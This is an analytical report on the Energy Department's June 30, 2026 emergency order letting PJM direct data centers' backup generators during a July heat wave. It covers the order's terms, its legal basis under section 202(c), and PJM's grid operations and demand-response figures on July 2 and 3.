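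A site drawing 50 MW needs at least 20 generators running if each can supply 2.5 MW, plus any spares. If one or two failed, PJM would get only slightly less relief, but a fault in their shared controls could keep the whole site on the grid.

The equipment can usually complete all this well within 15 minutes. Relaying the message to the data center may be the slower part, and it uses up some of the 15 minutes, which start with PJM's All-Call. If a transmission owner needed four minutes to reach the retail companies, and those companies needed another four to reach the site, its staff would have seven minutes left. The Warning helps mainly by letting everyone make the calls and check the equipment in advance.

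Fuel is a smaller problem if the generators run for only one afternoon. Data centers commonly store enough diesel to run for a day or more, so a few hours would leave most of it unused. Several hot days in a row could require deliveries, and any fuel the site burned for PJM would be unavailable if an outage followed.

The data center stays on its generators until PJM allows it to return. In the transmission procedure, PJM tells transmission owners when sites can safely reconnect, and brings them back in steps according to their size. In the capacity procedure, transmission owners relay the notice when PJM cancels the emergency, but the procedure does not mention a gradual return. Without one, several hundred megawatts could come back at once and recreate the shortage. The sites would also draw extra power for a while to recharge their batteries.

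### What can go wrong

In the simplest failure, PJM gets less relief than it expected. Some generators may not start, and a site may be drawing less power than its utility assumed. Some data centers may already have cut their use under paid demand response, which PJM calls on earlier in the sequence. If a transmission owner counted such a site's normal demand, PJM would count the same reduction twice. This is partly why PJM asks for updated figures during each event.

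Ofoegbu (2026), in *Emergency Procedures Roadmap*, reported that PJM had added the new Warning and Action messages to its public posting tool on June 30, the day Wright signed the order. PJM carried over users' settings for the messages it had only renamed, but users had to select the new ones to get them by email. A company that followed the tool only by email could therefore have missed a Warning, though the transmission owners would still have received PJM's All-Call.

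A more serious risk is that many data centers will leave the grid without being told to. Their protective equipment responds to voltage at the site, regardless of what the wider grid needs. The radio station Cat Country 106.3, covering PJM's summer outlook, reported that NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, warning that data centers can behave differently from traditional demand.

The sudden loss of about 1,500 MW that NERC described on the Eastern Interconnection was one such incident. On July 10, 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, and each attempt caused another short dip in voltage, for a total of six faults in 82 seconds.

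Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and data centers can usually run on batteries through a single dip. But some of their power supplies switch the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The grid's operators had not expected so much demand to drop off the grid this way.

Frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 cycles a second, and voltage in the area rose to about 7% above normal. Operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. The grid absorbed the loss, but the same reaction from a much larger group of data centers would be harder to contain.

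An Action under Attachment O would differ from the incident in ways that favor PJM's procedure. PJM would choose the amount of load in advance and spread the switch over several minutes. The grid would also be short of power, so a drop in demand would help correct its frequency. Voltage could still rise too far if many neighboring sites switched within the same few seconds, and Attachment O gives them a shared deadline but does not stagger their switches.

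The two situations could also overlap. A line fault during a heat wave might cause data centers to switch to their generators before PJM had issued an Action, using up load reduction that PJM was counting on for later. Their return to the grid would then be harder to manage, because PJM would first have to find out which sites had left.

### How much demand could switch in time

The presentations, minutes and manual drafts in which PJM developed the procedure do not give the total demand that could switch within 15 minutes. The replies to Hatch's April request would come closest, but those documents do not include them. The Energy Department's national figure of 35 GW is not a substitute, because it does not show how quickly sites could switch.

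PJM itself may not have had a dependable figure. On June 1, almost three weeks after the deadline for replies, Dajewski said PJM was still considering software improvements to help it identify backup generation at large loads and coordinate its use. In an emergency, PJM would rely on what the transmission owners reported after the Warning, when it might need the power within minutes.

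## June 25 to 30, 2026: PJM's request and the Energy Department's order

On June 25, the day after its members endorsed the new procedure, PJM began calling power plants back from repairs. Its Maintenance Outage Recall took effect at 12:01 a.m. on June 29, giving owners three to four days to finish or postpone the work. PJM also recalled transmission lines where it could.

On Saturday, June 27, Bryson emailed Wright to ask for PJM's third order of the year on backup generators. He expected temperatures in the nineties across much of the region between June 29 and July 3, and above 100°F in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones. PJM forecast a peak of 159,563 MW for Wednesday, July 1, and about 162,860 MW for Thursday, July 2.

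Bryson wrote that demand on both days would exceed the previous year's peaks and that July 2 might set an all-time record. His figures fell a little short of that. NERC put the 2025 peak at more than 160 GW, and *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) gives the record as 165,563 MW, set in 2006. But Bryson cautioned that the forecasts were preliminary and could rise with the temperature. Even at the forecast levels, PJM thought it might miss its day-ahead reserve requirement, and it expected to issue an EEA 1.

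Bryson said PJM might need the generators if the whole region ran short of power or if the lines into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones reached their limits. PJM would first work through the earlier steps in its new procedure. He asked for a decision by noon on June 30 and for an order to take effect at 11:59 p.m.

PJM posted the letter on its website and then took it down before Wright acted, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026). A notice of the request stayed on PJM's emergency procedures page, so for a time data center managers could learn from PJM's site that it had requested an order, but not what terms it had requested.

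### Who approved the request

Wright signed the order on June 30. He needed no one else's approval, and neither FERC nor any state regulator voted on it. He sent copies to FERC's five commissioners and to the utility commissions of 13 states and Washington, DC, only to inform them.

Regulators and others could object after the order was issued. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE 202(c) Order Rehearing Procedures*, anyone can ask to become a party within 30 days of an order being issued if it may directly and substantially affect their interests. The deadline for this order was July 30, almost four weeks after the order was due to expire. On July 28, the department's page for the order listed PJM's application and the order, but no challenge.

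Longer orders have attracted more opposition. On May 21, Wright ordered two units of the Eddystone power station in Pennsylvania to remain available for three months. Public interest organizations asked for a rehearing on June 18, according to the Department of Energy's page for that order.

Wright also signed a companion order for power plants on June 30, No. 202-26-32, which PJM had requested separately on June 29. Some news coverage treated the two orders as one or described only one of them. A Reuters report on the emergency declaration (Anil, 2026) cited the June 29 request, which concerned power plants and their permits.

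### The difference between authorizing and ordering

In its press release *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), the Department of Energy wrote that Wright *directed* PJM in one order to dispatch certain power plants as needed, and *authorized* it in another to direct backup generators. PJM could therefore comply fully with the second order without using that authority at any time during the three days it had it.

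The generators' owners had no such choice. In clause A of the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-33* (2026), Wright authorized PJM to direct the generators to operate, and in clause B he required the generators to do so. This duty begins only when PJM gives the instruction, because clause D limits their operation to the times that PJM sets. Without clause D, clause B could mean that every backup generator in the region had to start at 11:59 p.m. on June 30.

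Clause B matters for two legal reasons. Section 202(c) gives the Secretary power to *require* generation, so an order that merely permitted it would fit the statute poorly. The section also protects owners from environmental penalties only when they act to comply with an order. A data center that ran its diesel generators on PJM's instruction could claim that protection, but its claim would be much weaker if it had started them early as a precaution.

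Wright did not set a penalty for owners who refused.

### The terms of the order

#### The emergency and the trigger

Wright found that an emergency existed in PJM's region from June 29 through July 3. He gave four reasons: an "abrupt, unexpected increase in demand" compared with earlier forecasts, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities, and "other causes". He did not mention a shortage of transmission, although Bryson had named it as one of the two likely sources of trouble.

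As in January and May, PJM could use the authority as a last resort before or during an EEA 3. Wright added in brackets after "EEA 3" that he meant before "firm load interruption", or load shedding.

That addition lets PJM argue that it can use the generators in a transmission emergency, even though its transmission procedure does not involve EEAs. If the aim is to prevent load shedding, it should not matter whether a shortage of plants or an overloaded line is about to cause it. But Bryson had separately asked for local emergencies to be covered, which suggests that PJM did not think the usual wording was enough, and Wright left that request out of the clauses.

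The Energy Department's later conduct favors PJM's side of the argument. In its July 3 extension, the department noted that conditions on the evening of July 2 had nearly compelled PJM to use the generators "consistent with the previous order". The trouble that evening was in transmission, and Wright raised no objection. He also added transmission to the shortages he found but left the EEA 3 trigger unchanged, so an owner who wanted to resist an instruction during a transmission emergency could still have relied on the narrower wording.

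#### The generators covered, and those exempt

The order covers backup generators of every kind, including batteries and units directly connected to a site, whether or not they can synchronize with the grid. Wright does not specify in Clause A whose generators these are, but in his findings he describes them as belonging to data centers and to "other large load industrial and commercial customer sites". He gives no minimum size in either place.

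Clause C keeps January's exemption for generators that serve critical needs. Wright's list of these includes hospitals, 911 call centers, defense sites, first responders, air traffic control and "other similar facilities".

The clause is harder to apply to a data center than to a hospital. A large data center may host a hospital's patient records or a 911 center's software alongside ordinary commercial computing. Wright did not say whether that would exempt all of the building, part of it, or none of it. He also did not set up a way to claim an exemption in advance, so utilities and their customers would have had to decide what was exempt themselves, possibly in the 15 minutes that PJM's procedure allows.

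#### Environmental conditions

Under the statute, an order that conflicts with environmental law must require operation only during the hours necessary. Wright met this requirement through clause D, which restricts the generators to the times and operating limits that PJM determines. He set no cap on emissions or running hours.

Under clause E, owners must still follow "ancillary" environmental rules, such as those on monitoring, reporting and record-keeping, as far as they can during the emergency. An owner could exceed a permit's limit on hours but should keep a record of it. Under clause H, all the usual rules apply again once the order expires.

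Bryson had asked Wright to let the generators run regardless of federal, state or local environmental limits. Wright did not write a general waiver into the clauses, but one was hardly necessary because the Department of Energy had confirmed in February that the statute's protection covers such limits.

#### Reporting

PJM had to notify the department by the day after it directed any generator to run, and to list every generator it had called on. Under its own procedure, PJM asks transmission owners for a number of megawatts and does not choose individual generators, so it would have had to collect the list from the utilities afterward. The department could also ask for information on environmental and other effects.

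#### Costs

Clause G directs the affected parties to file with FERC any tariffs, changes or waivers they need to carry out the order. A tariff is a company's approved schedule of rates and terms. Wright added that the parties could recover their costs under section 202(c), but he set no price and did not say who would pay.

The calculation is fairly simple for a power plant, because it sells electricity. A data center running on its own generators sells no electricity, but it pays for fuel and wear, saves what it would have paid its utility, and takes some risk that its computers will lose power. FERC would have had to decide which of these costs counted and which customers should pay them.

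The owners could not earn money from PJM's capacity market either. That market pays plants and some demand response in advance for promising to be available, but under clause I, generators covered by the order are not capacity resources. A small part of PJM's paid demand response already uses customers' generators, and Wright did not explain how the clause would affect them.

#### Expiry

The order ran for exactly 72 hours, until 11:59 p.m. on July 3. PJM had to request any renewal before then, as it did.

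### What PJM asked for and what it received

Wright repeated parts of the request from Bryson's letter in the background to his order, so the two documents are easy to confuse, but only the order's operative terms are binding.

| Point | PJM's request of June 27 | Wright's order of June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Peak demand of at least 50 MW at each connection point | No minimum |
| Regional shortage | Last resort before an EEA 3, or during one | Granted |
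| Local emergencies and limits on key transmission routes | Included | Not in the clauses |
| Help from utilities | PJM may call on transmission owners and distribution companies | Granted, "as needed" |
| Disconnecting large loads | Expressly allowed, where lawful | Not in the clauses |
| Environmental limits | Set aside | No general waiver, but the statute protects owners who comply |
| Duration | June 30 to July 3 | Granted |

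For a data center, the largest difference between PJM's request and the order concerns disconnection. Bryson asked, as he had in May, for express permission to cut large loads off from utility power, and Wright again left it out. If a customer refused to switch off utility power, PJM could still use its older authority to order load shedding.

Bryson put the 50 MW definition in a footnote and explained that it was meant to give enough notice to the sites PJM might call on. The figure refers to a site's peak demand from the grid, not the size of its generators. He wrote that large loads would "include, but not be limited to" such sites, and that PJM might choose another threshold in later requests. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) correctly attributed the figure to PJM's request. Accounts that present it as a limit in the order are wrong,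 though PJM could still apply it because Wright let PJM decide which generators to use.

#### Was it a power to curtail data centers?

Many accounts described the order as permission to curtail. DiGangi reported in Utility Dive that PJM had approval to "curtail data centers and other large loads". Betz (2026) wrote in the Fox Business article *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* that the authority could temporarily reduce some data centers' power use.

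DiGangi's wording is fair if curtailment means cutting what a customer draws from the grid, although this curtailment would be mandatory and unpaid, unlike demand response. Betz's wording is misleading because a data center that switched to its own generators could keep every server running and use as much electricity as before.

Hanson (2026) went further in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, describing the order as letting PJM direct transmission owners to "curtail supply" to large loads with backup generation. Hanson writes for ReliabilityFirst, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in much of PJM's region. That description is closer to what Bryson requested than to what Wright granted. Wright's clauses are about making generators run and include nothing about withholding power from their owners.

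The choice of words also matters legally, because Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require generation, delivery, interchange and transmission but does not mention requiring a customer to use less electricity.

### Whether section 202(c) reaches a customer's own generators

A data center's backup generators belong to a retail customer, sit on the customer's side of the meter, and normally supply nobody else. PJM called them "customer-owned" in its January notice. A federal official's authority to order them to run is therefore less clear than the authority to order a power plant to run. Wright addressed the question in one sentence, writing that the words of section 202(c) are "a specific grant of authority" over generation, delivery and transmission.

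Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act keeps generating facilities outside federal jurisdiction except where the Act specifically provides otherwise. If section 202(c) is one of those exceptions, the general rule does not exempt a data center's diesel generators.

#### Arguments for the Secretary's power

The section lets the Secretary require "such generation" as will best meet the emergency, and that phrase is not limited to utilities, companies that sell power or plants connected to the grid. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes the section as giving the department broad discretion to require "almost any change" in how the US electricity system operates, as long as the change is temporary.

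The purpose of the section also supports applying it to data centers' own generators. When a data center generates 100 MW for itself, the grid has 100 MW more for everyone else, just as if a power plant had raised its output by that amount (ignoring line losses). It would be odd if the Secretary could order a distant plant to run to prevent a blackout, but not a generator next to the overloaded line.

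After the nearly identical May order, the law firm Gibson Dunn, which advises the industry, told clients that grid operators could, with the department's approval, "compel into service" private backup power. Its *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026) advised them to consider this risk when choosing sites and negotiating contracts. The firm was predicting what the department would do and did not examine whether a court would uphold this power.

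#### Arguments against it

One objection is that "generation" should be read in light of the words listed with it, which are "delivery," "interchange" and "transmission." Companies do those three things when they supply electricity to others, and a generator that feeds only its owner's building does none of them. On this reading, Congress in 1935 was giving the government emergency control over the power supply industry and was not thinking about equipment owned by the industry's customers.

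The usual division between federal and state authority offers some support. According to Mondaq's *Structuring Behind the Meter Generation to Manage FERC Jurisdiction*, a company that generates power only for its own use makes no sale, so FERC has no jurisdiction. Connecting to the grid can change that, because FERC has authority over transmission. Wright's order covers generators whether or not they synchronize with the grid, so it includes those with the weakest ties to federal jurisdiction. But these rules govern FERC's everyday work and don't settle how far an emergency power reaches when Congress wrote it as an exception.

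A stronger objection is that PJM needs the data center only to stop drawing power from the grid. The grid would get the same relief if a site complied by shutting down its servers and leaving its generators off. An opponent could therefore argue that the order is a compulsory cut in demand, presented as an order to generate because the statute does not provide for compulsory cuts in demand. The department can answer that Wright did require generation, and that an order within the statute's words does not become unlawful because it also lowers demand.

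In the closest Supreme Court ruling, *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the court allowed FERC to set how wholesale markets pay for demand response, even though the cuts come from retail customers, because it found that the payments directly affect wholesale rates. But the customers in that case had volunteered, and FERC had let states keep their customers out. The ruling shows that federal authority can extend past a retail customer's meter, but it does not establish that the government can compel a customer to cut its use of grid power.

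An order telling utilities to disconnect data centers would have avoided the question of whether the Secretary can command a data center, because a utility is plainly part of the power supply industry. But it would have raised the question of whether Wright could use section 202(c), which provides for requiring delivery of electricity, to make utilities stop delivering it.

#### The ruling on the Campbell coal plant

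The most important recent decision on the section is the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The federal appeals court issued it on September 11, more than two months after PJM's June order expired. It concerned the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner, Consumers Energy, had arranged to close in 2025 with the approval of state regulators and the regional grid operator. Shortly before the closing date, the department ordered the plant to stay open.

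Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the order and won. Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, reported that the three judges were unanimous. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for the court that section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply and that risk calls for immediate action by the department rather than by the states.

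Pillard drew this second condition partly from the sequence of the Act's provisions. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets FERC order connections and sales of power when a state or a utility asks. Section 202(c) then lets the department act on its own. The court took this sequence as a sign that Congress meant 202(c) as a last resort. It also relied on the states' long-standing control over which plants operate within their borders. In its view, the department may act only where states, utilities and regional grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond.

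The June 30 order would probably pass most of this test. It lasted three days, it responded to a forecast of extreme heat, and PJM had requested it after recalling plants and lines from repair. The court cited blackouts caused by extreme weather as an example of when the government had properly used the section. It also accepted that the section lets the department "sidestep" state authority over generation for a short time, which weakens the argument that state jurisdiction alone protects a data center's generators.

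An opponent of the order still has some arguments under this test. States license the generators and regulate the utilities that serve data centers, so they could have arranged the same switch in advance. By the end of June, Wright had issued PJM three such orders in about five months, and each one makes the need for the next easier to foresee. Much of the background to the June order also concerns long-term trends. Wright cited the growth of data centers, the retirement of power plants, two executive orders and the administration's AI plan, which had recommended drawing on existing backup power. The Campbell ruling leaves planning for such trends to the states.

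Critics had made that point before the court ruled. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review during the July heat wave by contributors who had filed a brief in the Campbell case, argued that the department has no power to make long-term decisions about a state's supply. The argument is strong against an order to keep a coal plant open after its planned retirement, but much weaker against a 72-hour order that could be used only when there was an imminent risk of load shedding.

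The Campbell decision may not be final. In October, the department asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). A coalition of states led by West Virginia made the same request in November, arguing that the panel had wrongly limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. If the full court agreed, the Secretary would have more freedom to decide what counts as an emergency. But Campbell is a utility's power plant, so even that ruling could leave open whether the Secretary can order a customer to run its own generators.

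## July 1 to 5, 2026: record demand and two warnings

PJM did not direct any data center or other large load to switch to backup generation during the heat wave. PJM's operations log for July contains two Backup Generator Warnings, on the evenings of July 2 and July 3, and no Action.

The log omits two calls for demand response listed in *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026), so the lack of an Action in the log does not prove that PJM never issued one. But PJM said on July 10 that it never had, S&P Global reported (Micek, 2026). On October 15, Souder (2026), PJM's executive director for system operations, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that PJM had still not used its authority over backup generators.

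PJM only warned that it might ask data centers to supply their own power, although the data company FactSet (2026) wrote that PJM had served the load partly by "asking data centers to self-supply during the peak". Some customers probably did run their own generators on those two days at PJM's request, but under paid contracts unrelated to the June 30 order.

### July 1 and 2

PJM got through Wednesday, July 1, without calling on demand response, although demand reached 161.6 GW, slightly above the 2025 peak. Thursday was hotter. The region's average temperature, weighted by where people use power, reached 97°F, a record for PJM, according to Dajewski (2026), in *June Hot Weather Operations*. It was 101°F in Washington and 102°F in Philadelphia. S&P Global reported that day that PJM was now forecasting demand of 166,241 MW, about 3,400 MW more than Bryson had told Wright to expect.

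PJM's demand response customers contract to cut their electricity use within 30, 60 or 120 minutes of a call. On Thursday PJM called the 120-minute group at 11:30 a.m. and the 60-minute group an hour later, so that both would start cutting at 1:30 p.m. It held back the 30-minute group until mid-afternoon.

At around 5 p.m., as demand neared its peak, some generators tripped offline. Between 4:45 and 5:36 p.m., PJM took six further steps.

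| Time on July 2 | What PJM did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Called demand response with 120 minutes' notice | Whole region |
| 12:30 p.m. | Called demand response with 60 minutes' notice | Whole region |
| 3:45 p.m. | Called demand response with 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones, including Dominion |
| 4:45 p.m. | Called demand response with 30 minutes' notice | Western zones |
| 4:49 p.m. | Told companies to give maximum support to voltage | Whole region |
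| 5:00 p.m. | Declared an EEA 2 and called emergency demand response | Whole region |
| 5:18 p.m. | Ordered power plants to emergency output | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:32 p.m. | Issued the Backup Generator Warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:36 p.m. | Issued the Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones |
| 5:55 p.m. | Metered demand peaked at 162,713 MW | Whole region |
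| 8:20 p.m. | Ended the Warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 8:30 p.m. | Ended the Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones |
| 9:00 and 9:30 p.m. | Released emergency, then other, demand response | Whole region |

On July 2, PJM issued the Warning four minutes before Deploy All Resources, reversing the order in Attachment O, the procedure its members had endorsed eight days earlier. The earlier Warning gave transmission owners a little more time to find out which data centers could switch.

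The Warning also covered a much larger area than the one in trouble. PJM's Mid-Atlantic region includes New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania as well as Baltimore and Washington, while the Deploy All Resources Action covered only the three zones around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia. Transmission owners far from the congested lines therefore had to prepare too. The log entry does not include the number of megawatts PJM expected to move.

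Much of the emergency demand response that PJM called at 5 p.m. could not have helped at the peak. Customers with 30 minutes' notice were due to cut their power use at 5:30, but those with longer notice had until 6 or 7 p.m. The later cuts were still useful, because the grid remained strained for more than two hours after the peak.

### July 3 and the second Warning

On Friday PJM started earlier, making its first call for demand response at 11 a.m. and declaring an EEA 2 at 2 p.m., three hours sooner than on Thursday. That gave even customers who get 120 minutes' notice time to cut their use before the evening.

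At 5:03 p.m. PJM ordered power plants in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones to emergency output, and at 5:22 it issued the second Backup Generator Warning, this time for the Dominion zone only. It ended both at 7:50 p.m. The log contains no Deploy All Resources Action for that day, so PJM appears to have issued the Warning without one.

The second Warning is more revealing than the first because PJM as a whole had much less demand to meet. Dajewski's table gives a peak of 168.3 GW on July 2 and 159.4 GW on July 3. Many offices were closed for the Independence Day holiday, and the western part of the region had cooled, with Chicago's high falling from 94°F to 86°F. But Washington's high rose from 101°F to 102°F and Richmond's from 96°F to 98°F, so the heat had moved toward the part of the grid that PJM found hardest to supply.

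### Why the danger lay around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia

#### Limits on imports

The three zones use more power than their own plants produce at such times, and the rest comes in over long high-voltage lines from the west and north. One group of these lines, the AP South interface, carries power from western PJM toward Maryland and Virginia. Dajewski reported that the interfaces into the three zones had reached their limits and that PJM had to use emergency procedures to control the flow.

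These were voltage limits. A heavily loaded line uses more of the reactive power that holds up voltage, so the voltage at the receiving end drops as the flow grows. Beyond a certain flow, the voltage can collapse and the collapse can spread, even before the lines get dangerously hot. PJM's 4:49 p.m. instruction to support voltage was meant to raise that threshold by having companies switch on equipment that supplies reactive power and set their generators to produce more of it.

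PJM's operators also limit the flow on parallel lines to what the remaining lines could carry if one tripped, because its power would shift to the others almost instantly, too quickly for anyone to start a generator. During the week of the heat wave, PJM issued 68 warnings across its region that a particular failure could force a utility to shed load locally.

PJM turned away imported power, which is the clearest sign that transmission lines were the problem. An industry procedure called transmission loading relief lets an operator cancel sales between regions when their flows overload a line. According to Dajewski's figures, PJM used it to cut about 12,200 megawatt-hours of imports over three days, while it was paying its own customers to use less power. Imports from the west would have added to the flow across the interface PJM was trying to protect.

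PJM also increased its available supply by cutting exports, including about 4,000 megawatt-hours of firm sales, which operators normally protect even at EEA 1. According to Hanson, the cuts to MISO, its western neighbor, and to other areas made PJM a net importer for part of July 3 and 4.

#### Broken plants

At the peak on Thursday, July 2, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service, up from 14,856 MW a day earlier. PJM had assumed 12.8 GW of outages in its summer planning, which Micek described as the average on the ten highest summer peak days of the previous three years. Thursday's outages exceeded that by about 5.6 GW, nearly as much as PJM expected to get from all its demand response.

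A plant outage inside the three zones does more harm than one elsewhere because replacement power has to come in over the same crowded lines. Dajewski's totals cover the whole region and do not show how many of the unavailable plants were in those zones. PJM attributed the Warning to both generation outages and transmission limits in the three zones, which suggests that at least some of the plants were there.

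#### Fading solar power

Demand peaked at 5:55 p.m., but net load, which is total demand minus wind and solar output, peaked later. When demand peaked, PJM's net load was 148,990 MW, and wind and solar were supplying roughly 13,700 MW. Net load then rose to 153,498 MW, so other plants and imports had to provide about 4,500 MW more than at the demand peak, even though people were using less electricity.

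PJM described the same pattern after two hot spells in September. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026) reports that solar output falls faster than demand around sunset and that transmission limits keep some of the remaining generation from reaching the congested zones around Washington. This would explain why PJM kept the July 2 Warning in force until 8:20 p.m., well over two hours after the peak.

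#### What prices showed

Wholesale prices point to the same area. PJM's electricity prices would be nearly the same everywhere if power could flow freely, but they rise where the lines cannot deliver enough. FactSet calculated that real-time prices from July 1 to 3 averaged $467 per megawatt-hour in the Dominion zone and $348 across PJM. That $119 gap compares with a normal gap of $34 for the year. Dominion's price had already reached $989.60 by early afternoon on July 2, hours before the generators tripped.

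PJM (2026) counted 41 five-minute intervals of shortage pricing in all of July. Prices rose in these intervals because reserves fell below the market's requirement.

### How PJM counted a record

PJM's record of 168,158 MW is an estimate of what demand would have been without demand response. The highest metered demand was 162,713 MW, below the previous record of 165,563 MW set on August 2, 2006.

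PJM calls the larger figure unrestricted load. It is the metered demand between 5 and 6 p.m. plus the power that customers would have used if PJM had not paid them to cut back. This figure is more useful for planning because PJM can't assume that the same customers will cut back every time. It also came within 1,000 MW of the demand PJM had planned for on an extreme day, which had a one-in-ten chance of occurring. FactSet wrote that demand on July 2 fell short of a new peak, while PJM announced a record. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on which figure is used.

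The two peaks differ by about 5,400 MW, so whether July 2 set a record depends on how much customers actually cut. The old record was 2,850 MW above the metered peak, which means July 2 was a record if demand response delivered at least that much at the time. That amount is a little under half of what PJM expected from these customers and about 37% of the 7.8 GW it had under contract.

PJM's spokesman, Lockwood, told Micek on July 10 that PJM would need 60 days to measure the response and confirm the record. Souder was still calling the record preliminary on October 15. It will probably stand, because even the poor results that PJM and its critics have measured were better than 37%.

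### What the paid customers did

PJM got through both evenings with paid demand response, which customers must provide under their contracts. A data center that left the grid under the June 30 order would have done so without a contract or an agreed price.

The two can look identical from outside, because some customers provide demand response by running their own generators. On both days PJM called all of what Baker terms emergency demand response, which consists of generators whose permits let them run only during an EEA 2. This category is 3% of the contracted total, which would be about 230 MW. Other customers may have started generators under the earlier calls, since PJM's main category covers every other way of cutting demand, including generators with looser permits.

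So some backup generators very likely ran in PJM on July 2 and 3, and a few may have been at data centers. They ran because their owners had sold that service. Baker's and Dajewski's figures do not separate data centers from factories, shops and other customers, so they do not show how much of the relief came from data centers.

#### 6,113 MW was a forecast

Micek and Hanson both described 6,113 MW as PJM's estimate of how demand response performed on July 2, and Micek described 5,037 MW the same way for July 3. In Dajewski's slides, the same numbers are the average reductions that the companies managing demand response customers expected to be able to deliver between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. He also gives an expected reduction of 5,470 MW for July 4, when PJM did not call on any customers. The numbers were reports of what was available, and the actual cuts could have been smaller or larger.

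The companies had until September 14 to send PJM the meter data that would show whether customers had complied. In the summer of 2025, demand response delivered 67% of the committed reductions, according to S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025). PJM was used to more than 90%, and its manager for demand response operations could not explain the shortfall.

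Even a verified figure may be disputed, because PJM and its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, measure performance differently. PJM calculated that customers delivered about 100% of their commitment when it called on them during the winter storm on January 25, 2026. Monitoring Analytics' *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026) puts the figure at about 50% in one place and 58% in another.

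The monitor explains the gap with an example. Two customers each normally draw 15 MW and have agreed to cut to zero, so together they have promised 30 MW. One cuts its use by 5 MW. The other increases its use by 10 MW. The grid is now 5 MW worse off than before, and the monitor scores the pair at minus 17%:

- monitor: (5 − 10) ÷ 30 = −17%
- PJM: (5 + 0) ÷ 30 = +17%

PJM scores them at plus 17% because it counts a customer whose use has risen above its usual peak as a zero reduction rather than a negative one. It also gives credit to customers who were already using little power for other reasons. The monitor's example is a shop that closes on Sundays, and January 25 was a Sunday. The July 3 holiday could have had a similar effect, with closed offices counted as having responded to PJM's call.

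The January result may not fully apply to July. Monitoring Analytics found that many customers were unable to cut their use in extreme cold, and a building that cannot turn down its heating in January may be able to turn down its air conditioning in July. But it also found that some chose not to comply, which they could do in any season. PJM did not penalize them, because it had not declared a performance assessment interval, when capacity that fails to deliver has to pay a penalty. It declared none on July 2 or 3 either. A new penalty for failing to comply with calls outside those intervals, at half the usual rate, takes effect in June 2028.

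#### How much was in the right place

In a transmission emergency, reducing electricity use in Chicago does little to relieve the grid in Virginia. The *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) breaks down by zone the 8,821 MW of load management registered for the year ending in May 2026. Dominion had 779 MW, Baltimore Gas and Electric 233 MW and Pepco 156 MW. Together, these three congested zones had 1,168 MW, or 13% of the total.

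PJM had less paid demand response under contract across the region in July, so the amount in those zones was probably no larger. PJM had called all of it by 5:36 p.m. on July 2. Backup generators at data centers were then the main source of relief left in the area, short of cutting off customers' power. Souder put the data center load on PJM's whole system at about 11,000 MW in October, and Virginia has the densest cluster. Switching even a modest share of that load to backup generators within 15 minutes could have provided as much relief as all the paid demand response around Washington.

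### The order that PJM did use

PJM made heavy use of the companion order, No. 202-26-32, which let ordinary power plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits. Dajewski reported that 94 generating units at 17 plants, with a combined capacity of about 3.25 GW, did so. Their owners counted 1,107 total hours above the limits, or about 12 hours per unit. The comparable order in January involved 39 units for a similar number of hours.

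The 3.25 GW is the combined size of all the units that exceeded a limit at some point during the order, not the amount the order added at Thursday's peak. Some of those units would have been running anyway and needed the order only for their last few hours. Still, Dajewski told PJM's Operating Committee that PJM had used every generator available on July 2, and losing even part of this group that evening would have left it with less spare capacity before it had to move data centers off the grid.

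In the June 29 request, Bryson listed limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia, wastewater and how much fuel a plant may burn. He referred to one unit on the attached list and asked to add others as they came up. By the end, the order covered 594 units at 51 plants, with about 20.4 GW of capacity, though most of the units never exceeded a limit.

PJM was still adding to the list during the emergency. The Department of Energy posted one version dated 5:15 p.m. on July 2, 15 minutes after PJM declared the EEA 2. Dajewski said the week's challenges included the permit limits and the way owners notified PJM of them. If a grid operator learns late in the afternoon that a plant is about to run out of permitted hours, it has little time to replace the plant's output.

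On July 2, the day PJM asked for an extension, Wright extended this order until 11:59 p.m. on July 6. PJM had to report daily on the units it had used, and its *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) of July 7 covers the last day.

### Whether the June 30 order fitted this emergency

Both Warnings were for transmission emergencies, but the order's trigger was an EEA 3, which is not part of PJM's transmission procedure. If PJM had issued an Action on either evening, a data center's lawyers could have asked whether the order covered the Action.

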